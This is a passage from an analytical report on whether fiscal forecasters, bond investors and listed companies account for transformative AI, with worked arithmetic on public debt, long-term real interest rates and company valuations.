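1.014³⁰ ≈ 1.52

and with one percentage point more, by

1.024³⁰ ≈ 2.04

Output per person would roughly double rather than grow by about half, leaving it 34% higher than in the baseline.

The effect on public debt is clear from an example in which debt starts at 95% of GDP, roughly the level the OBR expects in 2030–31. The OBR assumes that the interest rate on the debt will settle half a percentage point above the economy's growth rate. If the government raises just enough tax to cover all its spending except interest, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by about 0.5% a year, reaching 110% after 30 years. If growth is one percentage point higher and the interest rate is the same, the ratio falls by about 0.5% a year, reaching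 82% after 30 years.

But interest rates may not stay the same. In slides on its economic outlook, CBO (2026) expects American rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster. If British rates rose by the full point, debt would be back at 110%.

Growth would help more by making existing spending plans easier to afford. If ministers planned to spend 40% of GDP and the economy turned out 34% larger, spending the same amount in pounds would take only 30% of GDP. But governments rarely hold their spending plans fixed when the economy grows. In the OBR's scenario with 0.4 percentage points of extra productivity growth, debt in 2075–76 is lower than the baseline by 120% of GDP if ministers save the proceeds, but only slightly lower if spending grows with the economy. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, told the Lords Economic Affairs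 Committee that spending mostly kept up with growth in the second half of the 20th century.

Miles estimated that productivity would have to grow by 2.1% or 2.2% a year to hold British debt stable, provided the government did not spend all the gains. That is 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points above the baseline, an increase that matches the top of the OBR's range for AI. AI could therefore overturn the projections' main conclusion, that debt is heading for an unsustainable rise, without being transformative. It would only need to match the more optimistic mainstream estimates, on top of whatever the baseline already includes. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, simulates four AI scenarios over ten years and similarly finds that the growth rate affects deficits far more than any other variable.

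Social Security's trust fund has less time to benefit from faster growth. Its reserves will run out in 2034, after which it could pay only 83% of promised benefits, according to MyChesCo's *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Holds at 2034, Trustees Say* (2026). Paying them in full would require about 20% more income that year (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). An extra percentage point of wage growth every year from 2026 would raise income by only 8% by 2034, and would take about 19 years to raise it by 20%. By then benefits would have risen too, because the formula for new pensions follows average wages. Faster growth would probably make the reserves last longer, but Congress would still have to close much of the gap.

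### Growth without wages

All of this assumes that workers receive their usual share of the extra output. In a text box on AI and tax, the OBR also models a case in which the economy is no larger than in the baseline but AI moves income from wages to profits. Tax revenue then falls to less than 35% of GDP, nearly 4 percentage points below the baseline. The government takes an average of 46% of wages in tax but only 27% of profits, so it loses £19 for every £100 that moves from wages to profits.

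Social Security is more exposed, since its main source of income is a tax on earnings. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that labour's share of GDP will rise from 58.0% in 2025 to 61.2% in 2035 and then stay roughly constant until 2100. Its explanation doesn't mention AI. Its alternative projections are 60.5% and 62.0%, a range of 1.5 points for most of the century, although the share fell by 3.7 points between 2020 and 2025.

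A narrow range like this is a more serious flaw than a cautious growth rate. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, payrolls could shrink while the economy boomed, and none of the trustees' three sets of assumptions allows for that. For a pension scheme funded by payroll tax, labour's share of income could matter more than productivity, but forecasters discuss AI under productivity because economists have usually studied new technology that way.

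### Population and climate

Population projections don't need a productivity assumption, so AI could alter them only by changing births, deaths or migration. The UN projects all three for every country to 2100, largely from past trends. Britain's Office for National Statistics, whose projections the OBR uses, also works from past trends, with advice from outside experts. It expects British life expectancy to rise from about 81.5 years in 2025 to 86.5 in 2075, a gain of about five years, compared with about nine over the past half century. If AI cured cancer or slowed ageing, the 2075 figure would be much too low.

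Longer lives could add to government debt. In one scenario, the OBR assumes a higher birth rate and a higher life expectancy, of about 90.5 years in 2075, and debt ends up above the baseline by about 40% of GDP. A medical revolution that did not change output or retirement ages would have similar costs. The Brookings paper includes lower mortality among the ways AI could affect the American budget.

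AI would also compete for forecasters' attention with ordinary revisions, some of which are very large. Between the OBR's 2024 and 2026 projections, the expected British population in 2074 fell by about 10 million, mostly because statisticians assumed lower migration.

Climate modellers use five storylines about the 21st century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, each with its own course for population, income and technology. Two of them assume rapid technological progress, but even in the fastest-growing one, average incomes rise by only a few percent a year. Nobody assigns probabilities to the pathways, so their conventional growth rates don't imply that AI will change little. But a policymaker may wrongly treat the five as a complete list, as the students did with the pruned fault tree. Explosive growth could push emissions above the highest pathway, or make clean energy so cheap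 that emissions fell quickly. Taking AI seriously would therefore widen the range of projected emissions more than it would shift the middle.

### Why AGI is missing from the models

Since the early 2020s, people who expect AGI within a few decades have been asking why it is almost absent from economic and political models. Governments set climate targets for 2050 and economists debate the size of China's economy in 30 years, but hardly any of them mention AGI. Even a 20% chance that it arrives in that time would seem to make it the most important factor in these discussions. Possible reasons are that forecasters don't know about AGI, don't believe in it, have no way to model it, are protecting their reputations, or think plans are useless if it comes.

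Ignorance is the easiest of these to rule out here. SSA's actuaries summarise both sides of the argument about AI and productivity, the OBR's text box cites work on public finance in an age of AI, and Miles could explain what the optimists believe. These agencies did not leave their baselines unchanged because they forgot about AI. But discussing AI doesn't mean they considered AGI. In their chapter on productivity, SSA's actuaries treat AI as a successor to electricity and don't consider AI that could do nearly all human work.

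Disbelief in transformative AI doesn't explain the OBR's baseline very well, although it is common among economists, and AGI was long a minority concern even among computer scientists. Some people compare AGI to fusion power, which few long-term plans rely on because nobody has yet made it work as a source of electricity. Miles, however, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee there might be "a quite high chance" that Britain won't need to tighten its budget, because living standards will be so much higher in 20 years. He accepts the possibility but deliberately keeps it out of the central projection.

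The lack of a method is a better but incomplete explanation. Economists prefer to measure the effects of things that have already happened, and AGI hasn't. SSA's actuaries call future inventions and their effects "extremely difficult to foresee". Yet forecasters put numbers on other things they can't foresee. The OBR assumes net migration of 230,000 a year, although migration depends heavily on future governments, and it has a scenario in which an unspecified major shock hits the economy every nine years. The Brookings paper and the OBR's text box show that economists can also work out the consequences of an AI scenario once it is specified, but they have no agreed probability to attach to it. Climate forecasters can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but no comparable body publishes a consensus on AGI that a finance ministry could use.

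Caution about reputation is harder to test, because an official who left AGI out for fear of ridicule would be unlikely to write that down. The OBR's use of growth rates from past eras is consistent with such caution, since a rate Britain once achieved is hard to call absurd, but it is equally consistent with a sincere belief that history is the best guide. Reputation and self-interest can also lead people to overstate AI's importance. People who study AI may overrate it because it is their own field, as some of those who raised the question acknowledged.

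Miles argues that governments should plan for the futures in which AI doesn't rescue them, much as the scientist in the household example saves for a world without AGI. None of the three agencies argues that planning is useless if AGI comes.

### What a baseline is for

The agencies also have their own reasons for using a conventional baseline. SSA's *Key Changes and Results Under Intermediate Assumptions* (2026) explains that the trustees must by law show how far Social Security's revenue would fall short under current law, and so how large a change Congress would have to make. CBO likewise assumes that tax and spending laws will generally stay the same. Under such assumptions, American federal debt is projected to reach 175% of GDP in 2056, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, and British debt about 300% by the 2070s.

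The OBR does not expect debt to get that high. *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) describes the projections as illustrations, not forecasts. If the projections assumed that a future government would raise taxes in time, they would not show the problem, and ministers would have no baseline against which to measure a proposed solution.

These rules hold the law constant but not technology, so they can't justify any particular growth rate. The trustees call their central assumptions a best estimate, so a serious chance of transformative AI should be factored in. It need not change the central figure much, but it should widen the range around it. The current range of 0.3 points either side is narrow, given that the OBR cites estimates of up to 0.8 points from AI alone.

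The need for a neutral figure is a stronger argument for caution. The Trump administration assumes that the economy will grow by 3.0% a year, and expected AI gains seem to be an important reason, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Together with tariffs and lower interest rates, this growth assumption lets the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling. Any government could balance its budget on paper by choosing an optimistic enough forecast for AI. An independent agency that relies on the historical record makes this harder, because its figure doesn't depend on who is in office.

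The drawback of this neutrality is that assumptions can lag behind events. This year the trustees cut their long-run fertility assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls this a "long-overdue" recognition that fertility will not rebound. Birth rates change slowly enough that a late correction does limited harm. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees promise in *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) to re-evaluate the assumptions in later reports, and annual revision is a good reason not to guess too early about AI either. But Baroness Penn, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that AI could have large effects soon after the first clear signs. Miles said he would look for companies that cut hiring sharply despite expecting strong demand, and that he saw no obvious sign of this yet.

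Would a government that took AI seriously act differently? Miles said he would not want to gamble with the prospects of the next generation, but whether waiting is a bad gamble depends on the odds. The OBR estimates that Britain could keep debt at 95% of GDP in the mid-2070s by improving its budget balance, excluding interest, by 3.8% of GDP from 2031, or by 8% if it delayed until the early 2050s. Suppose that by 2051 everyone will know whether AI has made the improvement unnecessary, and let *p* be the probability that it has. Acting early costs 3.8% of GDP for 20 years in any case, and for another 25 years if AI disappoints. Waiting costs nothing at first, then 8% for 25 years if AI disappoints. Acting early is cheaper on average if

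20 × 3.8 + (1 − *p*) × 25 × 3.8 < (1 − *p*) × 25 × 8

which is true when *p* is below about 28%.

This sum treats 8% of GDP as only about twice as painful as 3.8%. Large tax rises and spending cuts usually do disproportionate harm, and if the harm grows with the square of their size, acting early is better as long as *p* is below about 77%. The sum also ignores the risk that investors lose confidence while the government waits. On these figures, someone who gives AI a one-in-five chance of solving the problem should agree with Miles, while someone who gives it an even chance has to decide how much worse a sudden, large adjustment would be. AI might instead move income from wages to profits without raising growth. Britain would then need a larger adjustment than the OBR's, and a government that had waited would have to make it from a worse position.

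## Financial markets: what long-term interest rates can reveal

Governments cover their deficits by selling bonds, some of which they repay only after 30 years. Investors who buy these bonds risk money on what a payment in the 2050s will be worth to them. Bond prices might therefore reveal, without a survey, whether investors expect transformative AI.

Inflation-linked government bonds are the most useful for this purpose. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yearly return, called the real yield, is what investors earn on top of inflation.

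In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and argued that they should be high if transformative AI were coming soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

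### Why riches or extinction should raise rates

People who expect to be rich or dead in 20 years have less reason to save. If enough people expect this, fewer will lend, and borrowers will have to offer higher interest rates.

The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much less people value something for each year they wait), and *g* is the yearly growth in people's spending. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Economists usually put *γ* somewhere between 0.5 and 5.

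With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would give a rate of about 31%. A yearly risk of extinction, *δ*, makes people discount the future further:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Each percentage point of yearly risk therefore adds about a point to the interest rate.

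### What a 20% chance does to a bond

The jump to 31% assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they think there is a 20% chance that a payment in 30 years will be worth almost nothing to them, because they will be dead or extremely rich. Growth of 30% a year over the last 15 of those years would make them about 50 times richer, so with *γ* at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fiftieth as much to them.

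A bond that will pay $100 in 30 years costs about $55 today at a real rate of 2%. The 20% chance lowers the price by about 20%, to $44, and raises the yearly yield by

−ln(0.8) / 30 ≈ 0.0074

or 0.74 percentage points, to 2.74%. It is tempting to average the two interest rates instead, which would give 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 31 = 7.8%. But investors average over what the payment will be worth, and a future with a 20% chance can remove at most 20% of the price, no matter how extreme it is.

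| Chance that the payment will be worth almost nothing | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points |
| 80% | 5.36 points |

Investors who agreed with the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues would raise yields even less. Those economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth. With *γ* at 1, investors with these beliefs would raise the 30-year yield by about 0.1 percentage points, even if they thought about AI every day.

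### Investors who fear for their income

The argument assumes that the people who buy bonds will share in the gains from AI. Imagine a worker who expects to earn the same in 30 years as she does now, except for a 20% chance that AI will halve her income. With *γ* at 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if that happens. A 30-year bond is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times as much to her as it would be without that risk, so she will accept a yield that is 0.61 percentage points *lower*.

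If she also thinks there is a 20% chance of riches or extinction, the bond's value to her is

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.0

times what it was, exactly the same as if she had never thought about AI. She gives AI a 40% chance of overturning her life, and her price for the bond doesn't change at all.

Models of whole economies also differ on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca's model of households racing to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, rates rise. His later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), finds that growth could increase from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead would rise from 6 percentage points to over 20. Blockworks, a financial news company, quotes the remark that these two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

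Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a riskier future can lower rates, and they discuss two other exceptions. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades to their lives, extra money may stay valuable however much they have. And if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer equally gives them no reason to save less. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which should still raise rates.

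### Growth and interest rates in the past

To test whether faster growth raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues compared real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the American data start in 1999, so by the end of 2022 only four year-end yields could be compared with growth over the next 20 years, and those 20-year periods overlapped almost completely.

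They also used surveys of professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for growth and inflation in 89 countries. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, they estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation and an allowance for default risk from ordinary bond yields. Real rates tended to rise when forecasters expected faster growth. A further test, which used patents as a source of news about growth from outside the bond market, gave a similar result.

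Some other studies have not found this link. Chow and colleagues argue that this is because those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation alone and did not separate long-term from short-term effects. When a central bank raises interest rates, growth slows over the next year or two, which hides the long-term relationship.

All these tests concern ordinary changes in growth. The main survey analysis excluded changes of more than half a percentage point in expected growth from one survey to the next, although the results mostly held when these were included. An increase from 2% to 30% would be more than 50 times as large as the biggest change in that analysis, so the prediction of 31% rates depends mostly on the formula rather than on the tests.

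### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead for reactions to news about AI. They tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. Under the formula, yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. On average yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

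Since many other events move yields, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, random dates matched the result 3.9% of the time for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13.2% of the time for 30 days. Only the 15-day result meets the usual 5% threshold. They also ran a test that kept the real release dates but shifted the yields in time, which gave 8% and 15%.

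The results are stronger for releases that seemed to signal faster AI progress. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Random dates matched the fall in yields around the 17 releases only 0.7% of the time for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer one. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

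Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a simple model, each release lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over 30 releases. That would be a strange conclusion to draw from increasingly capable models. Alternatively, each release may have lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points, or 2.9 points in total. Investors would then have to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which amounts to nearly 60% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations.

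One explanation links yields to the public debt. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron address the puzzle that good news about AI should raise interest rates but has not. According to Andrews and Farboodi, they argue that faster growth would make American debt easier to repay, so investors would accept less interest for holding it. However, the cost of insuring against an American default over five years showed no strong pattern around the releases.

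Other explanations depend on who gains from AI. People who own a lot of shares tend to save much of any extra wealth, and some of that money would go into bonds. Workers who fear for their wages would buy bonds too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run or modify freely, and rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among fewer people, but the two sets of dates differ in so many other ways that the evidence is only suggestive.

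Share prices are a reason for doubt, because Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. Lower interest rates and good news about AI should both have helped Nvidia. Its price swings so much that a modest rise could be hard to detect, but it is still odd that AI news would show up more clearly in government bonds than in Nvidia's shares.

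Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They define transformative AI as having a large and lasting effect on living standards or on the risk of extinction. Their results don't require anyone to expect 30% growth. A fall of 0.1 points could come from investors who expect AI to redistribute income but never do much more.

### What a yield of 3.19% could mean

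On 23 November 2026, American inflation-linked bonds had real yields of 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over 30, according to *US-Anleihen*, from the German financial site Aktiencheck (2026). The 30-year yield had been −0.6% at the end of 2021. By July 2026 it was 2.87%, its highest close since the government began selling these bonds again in 2010, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026).

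A rise of almost four points would be large enough to be consistent with even odds of riches or extinction, but there are several more ordinary causes. The US Federal Reserve had pushed yields down by buying bonds during the pandemic, and yields climbed once the buying stopped. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) points to the government's $40 trillion of debt and to competition from companies that borrow to pay for AI. Companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier.

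Expectations about the Federal Reserve also affect real yields. In November the ten-year real yield rose by 0.25 percentage points in four trading days, which Aktiencheck attributes to investors preparing for higher official interest rates. That rise is a third of what a 20% chance of riches or extinction would add to the 30-year yield.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing up interest rates, and mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion. This extra demand for loans can raise rates even if no bond investor expects AI to be transformative.

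To infer a probability from the 30-year yield, we would have to know what the yield would be if investors ignored AI. The table shows the probability implied by the yield of 3.19% for several possible values of that baseline.

| 30-year real yield if investors ignored AI | Implied chance that the payment will be worth almost nothing |
|---|---|
| 3.19% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 19% |
| 2.0% | 30% |
| 0.9% | 50% |

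None of these starting points is absurd, since the ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, long before ChatGPT, and long-term yields were below zero five years ago. If some investors also buy bonds because they fear for their income, the true probabilities could be higher than those in the table.

Halperin makes a narrower claim. In March 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, he said markets did not seem to be predicting 30% growth with "any strong degree of confidence". He also accepted that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. The arithmetic supports both points. If markets were nearly certain of 30% growth, the effect on rates would be unmistakable, but the effect of a one-in-five chance could be indistinguishable from the effects of the Federal Reserve, the deficit and Meta's data centres.

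### Could anyone profit from being right?

Markets correct a wrong price when someone can profit from it. An investor who puts the chance of riches or extinction from AI at 20%, while everyone else puts it at zero, can borrow 30-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back after the price falls by 20%. But if she is paid only when AI arrives, the profit will be of little use to her because she will be either dead or already rich.

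The usual reply is that the investor can profit before transformative AI arrives, once other investors come to share her view. This works if AI's effects build up over several years, but not if a catastrophe arrives without warning, because the price would not adjust in time for her to spend her winnings.

Waiting also costs money. She owes the long-term yield on the bonds she borrowed and may earn a lower, shorter-term yield on the cash from selling them. If the difference is 0.6 points, as it was between five-year and 30-year bonds in November, ten years of waiting costs about 6% of her stake. The greater danger is that yields fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If a recession cut the 30-year yield by half a point, she would lose about 16%, and a fund manager whose clients review her results every year might lose them before she was proved right. Pension funds and insurers can wait longer,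 but they often buy long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever they think about AI.

Households could make the same bet by borrowing heavily and spending the money. Few will, since they would have to repay the loan if they were wrong, and banks don't offer 30-year loans for things like travel. Chow and colleagues note that rates can respond even if households don't think ahead, as long as investors in financial markets do. The response therefore depends mostly on professional investors, who face the costs described above.

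Perhaps investors who expect transformative AI simply buy shares in AI companies. Then the expectation would already be in share prices, and bonds would be the wrong place to look. But share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. A share whose dividend *D* grows as fast as the economy is worth

*D* / (*r* − *g*) = *D* / (*ρ* + (*γ* − 1) × *g*)

If *γ* is 1, growth drops out of the formula, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the larger dividends. If *γ* is 2, faster growth makes the share cheaper. Extinction would make it worthless. Investors may therefore value an AI company highly only because they expect it to take business from others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposes also looking at companies that AGI could replace, whose shares should be cheap if investors expected AGI.

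### Inattention or disbelief?

People who manage and study bonds think about AI. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower interest rates for some years even if it eventually raises growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on rates. For this profession, the answer to the first of the four questions is yes, though an argument about saving and growth doesn't show that anyone had extinction or 30% growth in mind.

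We can't infer much more from the yield, because investors who think differently about transformative AI could all see no reason to trade at 3.19%. An investor who has never considered a 20% chance of riches or extinction will pay the same for a bond as one who has considered it carefully and rejected it. A third might accept the 20% chance but also fear for her income, and a fourth might accept it but see no way to profit before 2045.

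A reminder that contains no news could help separate the first two, since only an investor who had overlooked the scenario has a reason to change her price. Citrini may have provided such a reminder in February 2026 with an essay written as a memo from June 2028, which described an economy where AI had replaced office workers and spending had collapsed. Share prices fell around the time it was published. Halperin considers the episode a remarkable demonstration of how far ahead markets look, but he was not convinced that the essay's economics were coherent. If an imaginary memo did cause the fall, some investors had probably not thought the possibility through until they read it, much as the Stanford physicians gave too little weight to diagnoses that nobody had named.

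The fall may have had another cause, and one essay is too small a sample to settle the question. Andrews and Farboodi's method would work just as well on a list of widely read essays and speeches about AI that reported no new developments. If long-term real yields moved after those and stayed there, inattention would be the better explanation.

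## Companies: strategy, risk reporting and investment

Bond investors seldom publish their reasons for buying, but listed companies have to discuss their prospects in public. Their executives present results and answer analysts' questions on a quarterly earnings call. Those in the United States also file an annual report, the 10-K, which must list the most significant risks to the business.

Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, searched the transcripts of all 498 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held between 15 March and 11 June and found the term "AI" in 337 of them (68%), compared with a ten-year average of 103 calls a quarter. The count was 306 for the third quarter of 2025 (Butters, 2025) and 334 for the fourth, so the rise may be levelling off. The counts don't distinguish between a chief executive who expects AI to remake an industry and one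 who answers an analyst's question about a chatbot.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examines what executives expect from AI, using every sentence with a word such as "efficiency" in about 490,000 transcripts from 2000 to 2025. A language model marked whether each sentence concerned AI and whether it described the past, the present or the future. About 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the other productivity sentences. Executives clearly think of AI when they look ahead, but the study did not record how far ahead, so it counts a saving expected next quarter the same as one expected in 2045.

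Executives' talk about AI is partly about current costs. Companies often pay for AI models by the token, a small chunk of text. BCG's *As AI Scales, Focus Shifts to Costs and Human Oversight* reports that executives' mentions of token use and token costs each grew more than sevenfold in one quarter.

### What companies tell the regulator

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The share is higher among large companies. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that 83% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI among their risks in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. In Britain, 68 of the FTSE 100 companies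 did so in their 2024 annual reports, up from 11 a year earlier, according to a Deloitte survey reported by Malvern.

None of these figures is a separate count of AGI mentions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence", but they published a combined total for all their terms. They did not search for "superintelligence".

They also read the sentences about AI in 50 of the filings and sorted 444 risk statements by subject. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on harms to society such as cyberattacks, and 2 on reputation. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities or from AI displacing workers, although the sample included Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, whose leaders talk openly about building AGI.

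*Their capital at risk* (Greaves, 2025) compared each S&P 500 company's two latest 10-Ks sentence by sentence, using a language model to identify changes that added to the AI risks disclosed. It found at least one such change at 380 companies (76%). Fifty-seven companies added or expanded a warning that AI might not deliver the expected benefits, but only six mentioned the displacement of workers. At that rate, a sample of 50 companies would contain fewer than one such company on average, so it is unsurprising that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found none.

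In a typical warning, quoted by Greaves, the software company Palantir says that "there are significant risks involved in deploying AI" and that it can't be sure of any benefit to its business. Meta's filing, quoted by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, has almost the same sentence, so this is probably standard legal wording. The warning assumes a future in which AI disappoints and the company carries on with lower profits than it hoped.

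Essex Property Trust, which rents out homes in California and Seattle, comes closer to considering transformative AI. It warns that demand for housing could fall if employers use "new technologies and artificial intelligence to replace workers". But it lists this risk alongside slow job growth, as one of several possible changes in the general or local economic climate. Essex assumes something like a recession, in which some tenants lose their jobs while wages, rents and the company itself continue.

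Lawyers have a reason to list as many risks as they can, which might include AGI, because a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue if it happens. But the regulator asks for risks that are specific to the company, and human extinction is not. Annual reports are also slow to pick up new concerns. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a database of British reports whose creators warn that such reports look backwards and often appear after a significant delay. The filings show that few companies think advanced AI belongs in a 10-K, but a board could still have discussed it at length.

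### Rated from a list

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. They rated how severe each risk on a list would be over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The survey prompted these experts by naming AI. Like Chapman University's survey of fears, it also had them rate each item separately, so fifth place doesn't mean anyone would put AI fifth when deciding where to spend money. The category covers fraud and biased software as well as the loss of most jobs. Still, the results are awkward for a company with a five-year plan, because AI is near the bottom of the list just before the plan ends and near the top a few years after.

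Figures on the benefits companies get from AI concern the tools on sale today. According to The Corner's *25 per cent of S&P companies already reporting measurable benefits from AI*, Morgan Stanley found that the share of S&P 500 companies citing measurable benefits rose from 14% to about 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Such figures are weak evidence of how companies plan for transformative AI, because a company's gains from AI today may not indicate how much AI will change its industry. A retailer could get nothing from its AI agents this year and still lose its market to far better ones in 2036.

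### What lies beyond the five-year plan

A company that writes a five-year plan forecasts its sales, its costs and the cash left over for its owners for each year. To value that cash today, it applies a discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking a risk. The cash expected after the fifth year goes into a single figure called the terminal value, which usually assumes that cash will grow at a steady rate for ever.

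Suppose for simplicity that cash grows at the same rate from the start. If *C* is next year's cash, *r* the discount rate and *g* the growth rate, the company is worth

*C* / (*r* − *g*)

and the share of that value that comes from after year *n* is

((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*n*

A company that generates $100 million in cash next year, growing 3% a year after that, is worth $2 billion at a discount rate of 8%. Only 21% of that value comes from the five years in its plan. The table shows how much comes from later years.

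| Discount rate, with growth of 3% | Value from after year 5 | Value from after year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 79% | 62% |
| 10% | 72% | 52% |
| 12% | 66% | 43% |

The managers who write this plan never have to forecast the 2040s explicitly, but they do assume 3% growth for ever. Most of the company's estimated value depends on that growth rate, so if they chose it without considering transformative AI, they left AI out of most of the valuation.

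Suppose a company's managers put the chance of AGI at about 5% each year, as the pension saver does, and expect AGI to wipe out their market. With an 8% discount rate, the company's value falls from $2 billion to about $940 million. If they instead think AGI is equally likely to wipe out the company's cash or to double it, the expected value stays at $2 billion. A finance director who thought hard about AI could therefore arrive at the same valuation as one who hadn't considered it.

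Whether AGI changes an investment decision depends largely on how long the money is tied up. A company might buy software that costs $100,000 and saves $65,000 a year for two years. At an 8% discount rate, those savings are worth $116,000 today, or $107,000 with a 5% yearly chance that AGI ends them, so the software is worth buying in either case. The company might also build a factory that costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year for 25 years. Those earnings are worth $128 million today if managers ignore AGI but $84 million if they include the same 5% risk, which would make the factory a losing investment.

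A 5% yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect on this calculation as raising the discount rate from 8% to 13.7%. Many companies already demand returns well above what their investors require, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own projects. Such a company might turn down the factory even if nobody there had thought about AI.

Share prices can react to a company's long-term prospects even when the next few years look good. Bloomberg's *AI disruption is dominating conference calls as investors dump stocks* (2026) reports that shares in CBRE, a commercial property company, fell by 20% over two days in February. CBRE had just reported better earnings than analysts expected, but its chief executive then said on the earnings call that AI might reduce demand for office space in the long term.

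For the $2 billion company in the example, a 20% fall would mean losing nearly all the cash from the next five years, or about a third of the cash from after year ten. The remark was about the long term, so only the later loss fits it. Investors were selling many companies that seemed vulnerable to AI at the time, so the remark may not explain the whole fall. But the fall gives other executives a good reason not to voice doubts about the 2040s, so their silence on an earnings call is weak evidence that they have none.

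### Mollick's case for planning for several futures

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, writes in *Confronting Impossible Futures* (2024, on his site One Useful Thing) that many organisations plan a decade or more ahead, but very few seriously allow for AI to keep improving. This is his impression from talking to people in industry, universities and government, and he gives no count.

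Mollick accepts that nobody knows how AI will develop, but points out that organisations routinely plan for recessions, elections and natural disasters that may never happen. Many people inside AI companies sincerely expect AGI within a few years. An outsider doesn't have to believe them to see that AGI could arrive within the period a plan covers. He therefore wants organisations to prepare for four futures: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially, or reaches AGI. Even the first would bring years of disruption, as companies learn to use the AI that already exists.

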